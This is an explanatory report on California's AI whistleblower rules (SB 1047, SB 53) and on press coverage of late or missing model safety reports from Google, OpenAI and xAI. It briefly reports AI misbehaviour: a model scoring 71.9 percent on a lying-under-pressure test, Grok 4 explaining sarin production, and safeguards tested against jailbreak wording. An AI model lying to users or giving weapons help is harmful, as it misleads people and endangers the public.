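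The clause about terms of employment comes closest to what Vox had reported, but it would have done little for the people in Vox's stories. They wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and the clause protected only reports to two state officials, which OpenAI's exit agreement already allowed. The section also did not mention former employees, exit agreements or vested equity. The clause would have been more useful to a current employee whose confidentiality agreement had no exception for talking to the state.

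The expansion did not add a large new penalty. If retaliation also violated the Labor Code, the Attorney General could recover the civil penalty already set out in that code. By contrast, a violation of the bill that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. An employee could also ask a court for a temporary order against the employer, as the April version had already allowed.

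In August, Wiener cut the bill back. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Contractors no longer had to run their own whistleblowing programmes, because developers could let contractors' staff use the developer's channel. Officials now had to remove confidential or dangerous information from complaints before publishing them.

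These cuts left in place the right to report a danger that broke no law, and they were small compared with those elsewhere in the bill. Wiener also removed the planned state office, dropped the threat of perjury charges for false certifications, and limited civil penalties for most violations to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

### Did the reporting cause the expansion?

The timing is consistent with the reporting having influenced the rule. The rule changed little between April and June, and Wiener promised to expand it after the Vox stories and the open letter. In August, Bauer-Kahan gave a reason that matched the reporting. By then the agreements were notorious and citing them was politically useful, but the June analysis shows that her committee had already been paying attention to OpenAI's former employees.

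The effect of the journalism is harder to separate from that of the open letter. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law "focus[es] on illegal activity", and the most important change to the bill addressed that complaint. They published the letter themselves, so legislators could have read it without any news coverage. But Vox's reporting may have helped produce the letter, because OpenAI's release of former staff in May had made it safer for them to sign under their own names.

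California legislators also had older reasons to care about whistleblower protection. According to The Markup, Google employees called for better protection in 2021, after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team. That year Ifeoma Ozoma, a former technology worker who wrote a handbook for whistleblowers, co-sponsored the Silenced No More Act. Someone in the legislature might therefore have noticed the gap in SB 1047 without any news about OpenAI. For example, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff could have raised it, since the committee was due to examine the bill's enforcement rules anyway.

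The stories and the letter together probably caused the expansion, or at least made it larger. A draft or an email from June explaining the new wording would strengthen the case. The evidence does not support crediting them with the section itself, its anonymous channel or the bill's testing rules, all of which were already in the April text.

### OpenAI's opposition and the letter of August 22

OpenAI came out against the bill in August. It argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation", according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024). Meta and Google had made similar arguments, and Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

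The Markup found that the long letters Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower section. Google declined to comment on the section, and Meta did not make its California policy lead available for an interview. OpenAI pointed to its existing whistleblower policy.

The companies may have stayed silent in public because they expected the section to burden them little compared with audits and lawsuits over dangerous models. Arguing publicly against whistleblower protections would also have been awkward so soon after the Vox stories. The August cut to contractors' duties suggests that somebody had objected to part of the section in private. The companies' public silence probably made the expansion easier to keep.

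William Saunders and Kokotajlo replied to OpenAI on August 22 in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely and honestly, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

The two men's first example of OpenAI's conduct was its exit agreement, and they also cited the India test and the 2023 security breach. Their letter links to Vox's story about the leaked documents and to the New York Times stories of June 4 and July 4, so the reporting gave them published evidence for their lobbying.

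Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the federal efforts OpenAI had pointed to as an alternative did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. They also argued that OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul already covered most of what SB 1047 required. On this view, the bill would mainly make the company prove that it was keeping those commitments. They accepted that the bill protected only reports to government officials, and described this as a way to protect companies' legitimate secrets.

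This letter came too late to affect the whistleblower section, because the legislature printed the last amendments on the same day. It could have influenced only the votes and the governor. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, and the Senate gave final approval on August 29. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto reported that more than 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also publicly supported the bill. The firm quoted their arguments for testing the most powerful models and putting safeguards on them.

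### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. He argued that it would therefore miss small models in dangerous settings and overregulate large models in harmless ones.

These grounds did not concern the whistleblower section. If anything, his objection applied less to the expanded section than to the rest of the bill, because employees could report a danger from a model of any size. But a California governor cannot sign one section of a policy bill and reject the others, so the veto also blocked the protections against retaliation, as Broad-Cavanagh (2024) noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*.

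The reporting had a small effect on SB 1047, and it did not last. It probably helped change who could be told about a danger and what counted as one, but the bill never became law. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. Its whistleblower rules, as published by FindLaw, covered a narrower group than SB 1047's, employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

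## Whom does SB 53 protect, and how was it narrowed?

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to employees whose jobs include dealing with the risk of serious AI incidents. They may warn the government of a catastrophic danger even if their employer has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation, and contractors generally have no protection. The bill treated all employees alike until September 2025, when Wiener narrowed it after talks with Governor Newsom's administration and industry.

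The right to report a danger even when no law is broken first appeared in SB 1047, probably in part because of the 2024 reporting. Newsom vetoed that bill, so any lasting effect of the reporting on California's whistleblower law would have to appear in SB 53.

### The governor's working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to recommend a policy on the most advanced AI models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group took comments on a draft until April 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

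The group opened its discussion of whistleblowers with the "Right to Warn" letter, which it said "several current and former employees at frontier AI companies" had signed. Its reference list includes no news stories about OpenAI. The group wrote in a footnote that it had "deliberately" avoided the question of how whistleblower rules interact with non-disclosure agreements. It therefore addressed the signatories' general argument but not the kind of contract that Vox had exposed.

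The group pointed out that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law, so it suggested that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities". Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint about the India test concerned this kind of lapse, though the group did not mention it.

The group took no position on whether to cover contractors. It wrote that covering them might make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels.

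### The bill before September

Wiener's bill of March 2025 came before the final report. It had two parts, both of which had appeared in SB 1047: whistleblower rules and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 8, any employee of a developer could report a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Employees could also report false statements about how the developer managed such risks.

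Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. SB 1047 had contained the same requirement before Vox's first story, so the idea did not originate with the reporting.

The committee's staff cited one news story, a Washington Post article about universities' lack of computing power. The bill's supporters made arguments closer to the reporting on safety lapses. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, and its allies wrote to the committee that AI companies' non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could keep employees from reporting safety concerns to the government. They also repeated the "Right to Warn" signatories' argument that dangerous conduct may be legal in a nearly unregulated industry. They did not cite a story about OpenAI, and mentioned the company only as one of several that already had an internal reporting process.

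On this evidence, the open letter influenced the debate over SB 53 more directly than any article did. The sponsors' complaint about contracts may well have come from Vox's stories, since few outsiders had known about such terms before. But Wiener already had SB 1047's text to work from, so most of the reporting's influence on SB 53 probably dates from the summer of 2024, when legislators widened that bill.

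In July, Wiener added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, which Encode AI (2025) welcomed as drawing on the working group's recommendations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's whistleblower protections still covered every employee of a large developer and now extended to some outsiders. A developer could not use a contract to stop an outside organisation that assessed its risks, or that organisation's staff, from reporting a danger to the government.

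### The September amendments

Wiener amended the bill again on September 5, a week before the final votes. The July version compares with the law as follows.

| | July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Which employees may report a danger that breaks no law? | All | Those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| May a developer's contract stop outside risk assessors from reporting? | No | The law does not forbid it |
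| How great must the possible harm be? | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Can the harm build up over several events? | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" | No, it must come from a single incident |
| Which cyberattacks count? | Those that a model carries out or assists | Those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |

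The lower casualty threshold widened the bill, and the other changes in the table narrowed it. For example, if an employee finds that a model is helping human criminals attack hospitals, the danger no longer qualifies under the cyberattack heading, however many people might die.

The committee's staff had six days to analyse the new text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for September 11, lists the removal of contractors among the main changes. The staff warned that this would leave auditors and red-teamers, people who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, without protection. Their list omits that most employees had lost the right to report a danger that broke no law, which a reader could learn only from the new definition in the description of the bill.

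Nobody at the committee hearing asked which employees the bill's whistleblower rules covered, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener told the committee that "someone who's working at a AI lab" should be able to report a danger without fearing retribution. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, praised the rules as an important part of the bill. The committee passed it by 12 votes to 1.

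It is unclear who asked for the narrower definition. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders". His colleague Sunny Gandhi later told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

When the outlet asked who had been involved, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but no communications with Wiener's office. His staff acknowledged talking with the trade group TechNet and receiving "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill. Industry pressure very probably contributed to the change, but these facts do not show which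 company or official proposed the wording.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the narrowed bill. They argued that existing law already protected people who reported violations and that the bill created a special standard for one industry. They also complained that employees and companies would disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger".

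### What the law provides

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. The whistleblower rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main terms are these:

- Covered employees. Only the employees in the definition above qualify. "Critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model that leads to injury or property damage, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk.
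- Subject. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that a catastrophic risk creates, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists.
- Recipients. The report may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem.
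- Contracts. The company may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents such a report, and may not retaliate against someone for making one.
- Internal channel. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. It must leave out any officer or director whom the report accuses.
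- Remedies. Employees who sue must show that their report contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

The rules cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models as well as its largest ones. They do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or publishes a warning.

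The remedies have some weaknesses, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI. Under the law, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower protections, but up to $1 million for breaking the publication rules. An employee's lawsuit is therefore a much greater threat to a large company than the whistleblower fine.

LawAI also found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the internal channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under SB 53.

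### A tester, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose three people at a large frontier developer see test results showing that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Managers plan to release the model unchanged. The first is an employee who tests models for such dangers, the second is an employee who maintains the billing system, and the third is a contract red-teamer.

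The tester is clearly a covered employee. She can take the results to the Attorney General before the release, and the company cannot enforce her confidentiality agreement to stop her. If it fires her, it has to prove that it would have fired her even if she had not reported the results.

The billing engineer has no such right under SB 53, because his job doesn't involve safety incidents. But section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects him if he reports a suspected violation to the government or, as LawAI notes, to someone at the company with authority over the matter.

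SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to him by creating new rules that an AI company can violate. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer's protection therefore depends partly on what his employer chose to put in its framework. If the framework promised to hold back a model with these test results, releasing the model would break the law, and he could report it with protection. Otherwise, he might have nothing to report except the danger itself.

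Other engineers may be borderline cases. LawAI points out that a court could treat anyone who works on information security as a covered employee, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A court could also limit the term to a small safety team. Until a court decides, many employees will have to guess whether the law covers them.

Contractors are in the worst position, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers people who are not employees, and a company could end a contract because of a report. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but an outside red-teamer on a short assignment probably could not. The July bill would have stopped companies from using contracts to block reports, though the July analysis describes no ban on retaliating against outside assessors.

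This is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire outsiders to look for the dangers the law covers. The contractor in the example has the same evidence as the tester and may have found it first.

### Does the law protect warnings before harm occurs?

In an investigation published around the end of 2025, the San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53's language gives "a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". It compared the law with federal whistleblower rules for aviation, cars and railways, and with California's health care law. According to the outlet, the transport laws cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of any safety hazard, while the health care law also covers patients. In its comparison table, SB 53 was the only law that did not protect people who reported a problem before it caused harm.

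A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the Public Press is wrong about that last point. A "danger" exists before any harm occurs, and the California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities "will materially contribute" to mass casualties or damage. An employee who reports a violation, such as a misleading safety statement, does not have to wait for harm either.

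The mistake seems to come from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, since most types of incident it lists require actual harm. That definition determines which employees the law covers and which events a company must report, but it does not limit covered employees to reporting harm that has already occurred.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early version, told the outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This also overstates the requirement, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof. But the threshold could still deter people from reporting, because a tester may have good reason to think a model is dangerous without knowing whether an accident would injure 30 people or 300. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law can cover a danger to a single person.

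The outlet is right that many early warnings have no protection. SB 53 does not cover an employee who warns that a loss of control might kill one person, or that a chatbot will encourage a teenager's suicide, unless the company has also broken a law. Wiener told the Assembly committee that such a suicide "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", but a single death would not, because the threshold is more than 50 people.

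### Was the narrowing justified?

Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects employees who report dangerous practices that may be legal. Workers in other industries already had similar protection, but the law gave the AI workers it covers broader protection than section 1102.5, which protects only reports of legal violations.

Gandhi defended the narrower definition. He argued that if too many people had access to the protections, more might use them unfairly, and companies could lose trade secrets or be "dragged in public". LawAI adds that the covered employees are probably best able to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed.

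The worry about publicity is weak, because the law protects only reports made inside the company or to the government. It also exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Covering all employees would have given more people a protected way to send sensitive information to the state, and some of their reports would have been mistaken. But the law requires reasonable cause, which excludes reckless accusations. The companies' interest in secrecy could justify limits on where a report goes, but it is a poor reason to deny protection to an engineer who has the same evidence as a tester.

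The Public Press also claimed that SB 53 fell short of the working group's recommendations, which it said included protection for all employees and contractors. But the group had left open whether to protect contractors. Wiener could reject broader coverage without contradicting the report, though he could not cite it to justify excluding most employees.

### Would the rules have covered the insiders of 2024?

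SB 53 would probably not have protected Kokotajlo, the "Right to Warn" signatories or the Washington Post's sources for the disclosures they are known for, because it does not protect speaking to reporters or publishing a letter. OpenAI also may not have been a frontier developer under the law during the events they described, since the most advanced models of the time had probably used too little computing power.

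If SB 53 had applied to OpenAI, it would not have changed most of the company's exit agreement, and neither would SB 1047. OpenAI could still have asked a departing employee never to criticise it in public.

SB 53 bans retaliation in general and does not list salary, benefits or equity, although The Public Press wrote that it protects the first two but not equity. Cancelling a current employee's equity because of a report to the Attorney General would therefore probably violate the law. A separate clause about equity means only that a fall in a company's value does not count as property damage. The law does not mention former employees, the people OpenAI had threatened.

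Some of the insiders could have made a protected report while still employed. Kokotajlo's work on AI governance might have made him a covered employee. The India test did not threaten mass casualties, so he would have had to show a violation. If OpenAI had published a framework promising that its safety board would review such tests, and had then broken that promise, he could have reported it. Section 1102.5 would have protected him even if he was not a covered employee.

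The employees who tested GPT-4o would clearly have been covered employees. But they expected the model to pass, and a one-week test is not in itself a catastrophic danger. They too would have had protection only if OpenAI's framework had required more time or a step that the company skipped.

The rules might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner most. OpenAI fired him after he warned its board about security, though it denied a connection. He would have had to convince a court that he was a covered employee and that he either had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe or had reported a violation. If he also showed that his warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

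## Did reporting on missing safety reports make companies publish them?

Press coverage had only a small effect. In 2025 journalists found that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had released models without the safety reports that usually accompany them. Google published a short report 13 days after one of the first stories, and the coverage may have sped up its release. OpenAI declined to publish one. xAI took weeks or months, and by then new European rules had given it another reason to publish. California's SB 53 has since made such reports mandatory, which probably explains xAI's behaviour in 2026 better than press attention does.

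Unlike the 2024 stories, these did not depend on leaks, because anyone could see that a safety report had not been published. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on their most advanced new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, all three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. They agreed to be open about their models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing those risks.

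### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, with no information about safety tests. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card at the production launch, according to TIME. But Google had already opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with Google's promises to governments.

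Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". On April 28 it expanded the card to 17 pages, adding results from specific tests, and concluded that the model was significantly better at tasks such as hacking but not yet dangerous. It published a longer technical report in late June.

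Google would probably have published something without the stories, since it had told Fortune that a report was coming before either outlet's story ran. But it said so in answer to a reporter, and it later released the card while still describing the model as a "preview". The coverage may have led Google to release the card sooner, unless Doshi counted the preview as the production launch.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also said that the company would publish a detailed technical report only "once per model family's release". Bankston warned that Google might therefore publish no separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding, even though these versions can behave quite differently from the original model.

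### The British politicians' letter

In an open letter on August 29, 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed politicians to ask for signatures. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

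The letter's best-supported complaint was about outside testing. Google had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. Its expanded model card mentioned outside testers but named none. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, calls this lack of disclosure an explicit violation, but argues only that the late card broke the "spirit" of a commitment.

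In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive, the signatories asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so.

Google replied through the press that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Google gave the institute access only after the model's public release.

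That disclosure was the letter's one visible result, and it came nearly five months after Fortune first asked. TIME had also questioned Google, so the letter was only part of the reason. Google is not known to have accepted any of the three requests. The signatories had no law to invoke, because the British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025. When reporters asked about the missing safety report, a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate ...", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), published the next day. A month later OpenAI put the model into ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave a smaller version to everyone, TechCrunch (2025) reported, but it still did not issue a system card.

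OpenAI's explanation had some basis. Its newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many tests, and it published a safety report for both on the day it released them. The White House commitments covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so OpenAI may not have broken them.

A model can be dangerous without being the most capable. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model it had judged to pose some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to prevent its release. SplxAI, which sells security testing, found in its own tests that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, and it tested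 for everyday misuse rather than catastrophic risks.

### xAI's framework and Grok 4

xAI had also promised a safety framework at Seoul. In February 2025, it published a draft that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and it planned to update the draft within three months (xAI, 2025). The May 10 deadline passed without an update. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, and Wiggers (2025) reported it in TechCrunch on May 13 in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*.

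xAI then released Grok 4 on July 9 with no system card. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published on July 17. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Both documents appeared on August 20. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model scored 60 to 71 percent on a test of practical virology on which human experts score about 22 percent. xAI considered the model's biological knowledge its greatest concern and had added filters against questions about weapons. By then, customers had been using Grok 4 for six weeks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) says the model at first had "no meaningful safety guardrails". If xAI had published a report at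 release, outsiders would have learned about the danger when they most needed to know.

The card gave more test results than Google's first one, but its assurances were weak. xAI relied on safeguards to keep the model safe, and tested them on a fixed set of harmful requests, some with "jailbreak" wording to get round refusals. Stein-Perlman pointed out that xAI did not mention having people search for new ways past the safeguards. About a week after the card appeared, he found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make the nerve agent sarin if asked directly. He also noticed that xAI had removed the UK AI Security Institute's name as an outside tester a day or two after publication. The company did not announce the edit or change the date on the card.

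In its final framework, xAI (2025) limited releases to models with a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that people would use that model for coding and not as a general assistant, but the framework had no such exception. The Information reported the breach when Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

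### How much did the stories achieve?

| Missing document | Release or deadline in 2025 | Story | Publication | Days from story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Released March 25 | April 3 | April 16, then April 28 with detailed results | 13, then 25 |
| GPT-4.1 system card | Released April 14 | April 15 | None | None |
| xAI's final framework | Due May 10 | May 13 | August 20 | 99 |
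| Grok 4 card | Released July 9 | July 17 | August 20 | 34 |

xAI published the Grok 4 card and its framework together, 34 days after Fortune's story on Grok 4 and more than three months after the story about the framework. Publishing both at once suggests that something other than either story set the date. The more likely cause is the European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models, which had taken effect on August 2, though xAI has not explained the timing. xAI noted in the card that it covered versions available to customers "including in the EU". The company evidently did little to publicise the card, since TIME reported nine days later that Grok 4 still had no safety report.

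The stories also put less pressure on companies than Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements, which got results within a week. No employee stood to lose money over a missing report. Late or thin reports were common, so a company that published late could point to competitors that had done the same. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report for its Deep Research tool that winter, and critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's.

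### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 replaced these promises with legal duties for frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the main ones in its September 2025 analysis:

- Framework. A large frontier developer, with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
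- Release report. A frontier developer must publish a report before or at the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A model card can serve as the report.
- Incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
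- False statements. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not make them about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
- Penalties. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports stay confidential, though from 2027 the state must issue anonymised summaries.

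These rules would have ruled out most of the excuses companies gave in 2025. Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is exempt, but Google could hardly have claimed that exemption for a release to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could not have avoided publishing a report by saying it had a better model, because the duty depends on the computing power used in training. But if GPT-4.1 took less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations to train, the law would not have required a report on it.

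The law may not ensure that the reports are complete. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so Google's first card might have complied with a few more paragraphs summarising its risk assessments.

### Did the missing reports influence the law?

There is little sign that reporting on missing safety reports led lawmakers to require them. The committee's staff wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", but did not mention any that were missing or late. To justify requiring release reports, they quoted the governor's working group, which had compared AI companies' private knowledge of risks with the tobacco industry's knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

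After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The office named Google and OpenAI among the companies that had made commitments, without accusing either of breaking them, and praised several California developers for "industry-leading safety practices". Wiener may have wanted to avoid antagonising companies whose opposition could still have led to a veto.

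Anthropic came closest to using missing safety reports as an argument for the law. It warned the committee that without it, competition might push AI companies to cut their safety work and publish less about it. But it cited Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that already followed good practice.

Proposals to make publication compulsory also predated the stories. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols, and the working group released a draft of its report on transparency in March 2025, before the press had covered any of the three cases. Wiener added the publication requirements to SB 53 in July, so he could have had the missing reports in mind, but the public record does not show that he did. At most, the coverage made it harder to argue that voluntary promises were enough.

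### What legislators cut

The transparency rules lost much of their force in the September amendments, which the committee's staff said were meant to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press attributed the weakening to industry lobbying, in Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The main cuts were these:

- Audits. The earlier bill required independent audits from 2030. The final law requires none.
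- Fines. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Companies covered. The revenue threshold for the strictest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Incidents. Some categories now count only if someone has actually suffered harm.
- Internal use. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of models that they use only themselves. They send the state confidential summaries instead.
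- Updating the rules. The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. A state department will recommend changes to the legislature instead.

The loss of audits matters most, because outsiders can see that a report is missing but can't tell whether a published one is true. When xAI deleted the name of its outside tester, readers lost their best way to check a claim about Grok 4's hacking ability, whereas an auditor could have asked to see the test results.

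The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the bill weakened further. They objected to a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. With such a grace period, Google and xAI could have published their model cards when they did in 2025 without being fined.

### Have companies published on time since January 2026?

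Companies mostly seem to have published the missing safety reports, though no full count of releases and reports is known. xAI has changed the most. Two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and declared that it "complies with" the law, citing it by section number. It has since published model cards for several models, including Grok 4.20 (xAI, *Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026).

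It is less certain that xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, publishes model cards on the day of release. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 9, 2026 without a card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), an article on the small news site Forkast. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists, but it is unclear how long it took to appear. The company has become more open about corrections. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12 and revised five days later, lists the changes, including corrected results on four tests. A year earlier, the company had edited the Grok 4 card without telling anyone.

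Google and OpenAI already published reports for most of their leading models, so the law had less to change. OpenAI issued a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, though critics dispute whether it followed its own framework. The clearest delay came from Google that month. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the update more than doubled the previous model's score on a reasoning test. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to the ones for the older model. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspected that this new model had been running Deep Think all along. Bankston had feared something similar when Google promised a full report only once per model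 family.

The law explains xAI's change in behavior better than press coverage does. The company had left reporters' questions unanswered in 2025, and its December framework named the statute and appeared just before the deadline. European rules are a serious rival explanation, since xAI (2026) promised in its June framework to make yearly assessments of "systemic risk", a term from EU law. A definite legal duty with a deadline probably mattered more than fear of the fine. Gallagher noted that $1 million per violation means little to a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

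Outsiders still do much of the checking. The Midas Project questioned Google about Deep Think, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors who would have done so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, still treats the frameworks' level of detail as a choice for California to make.

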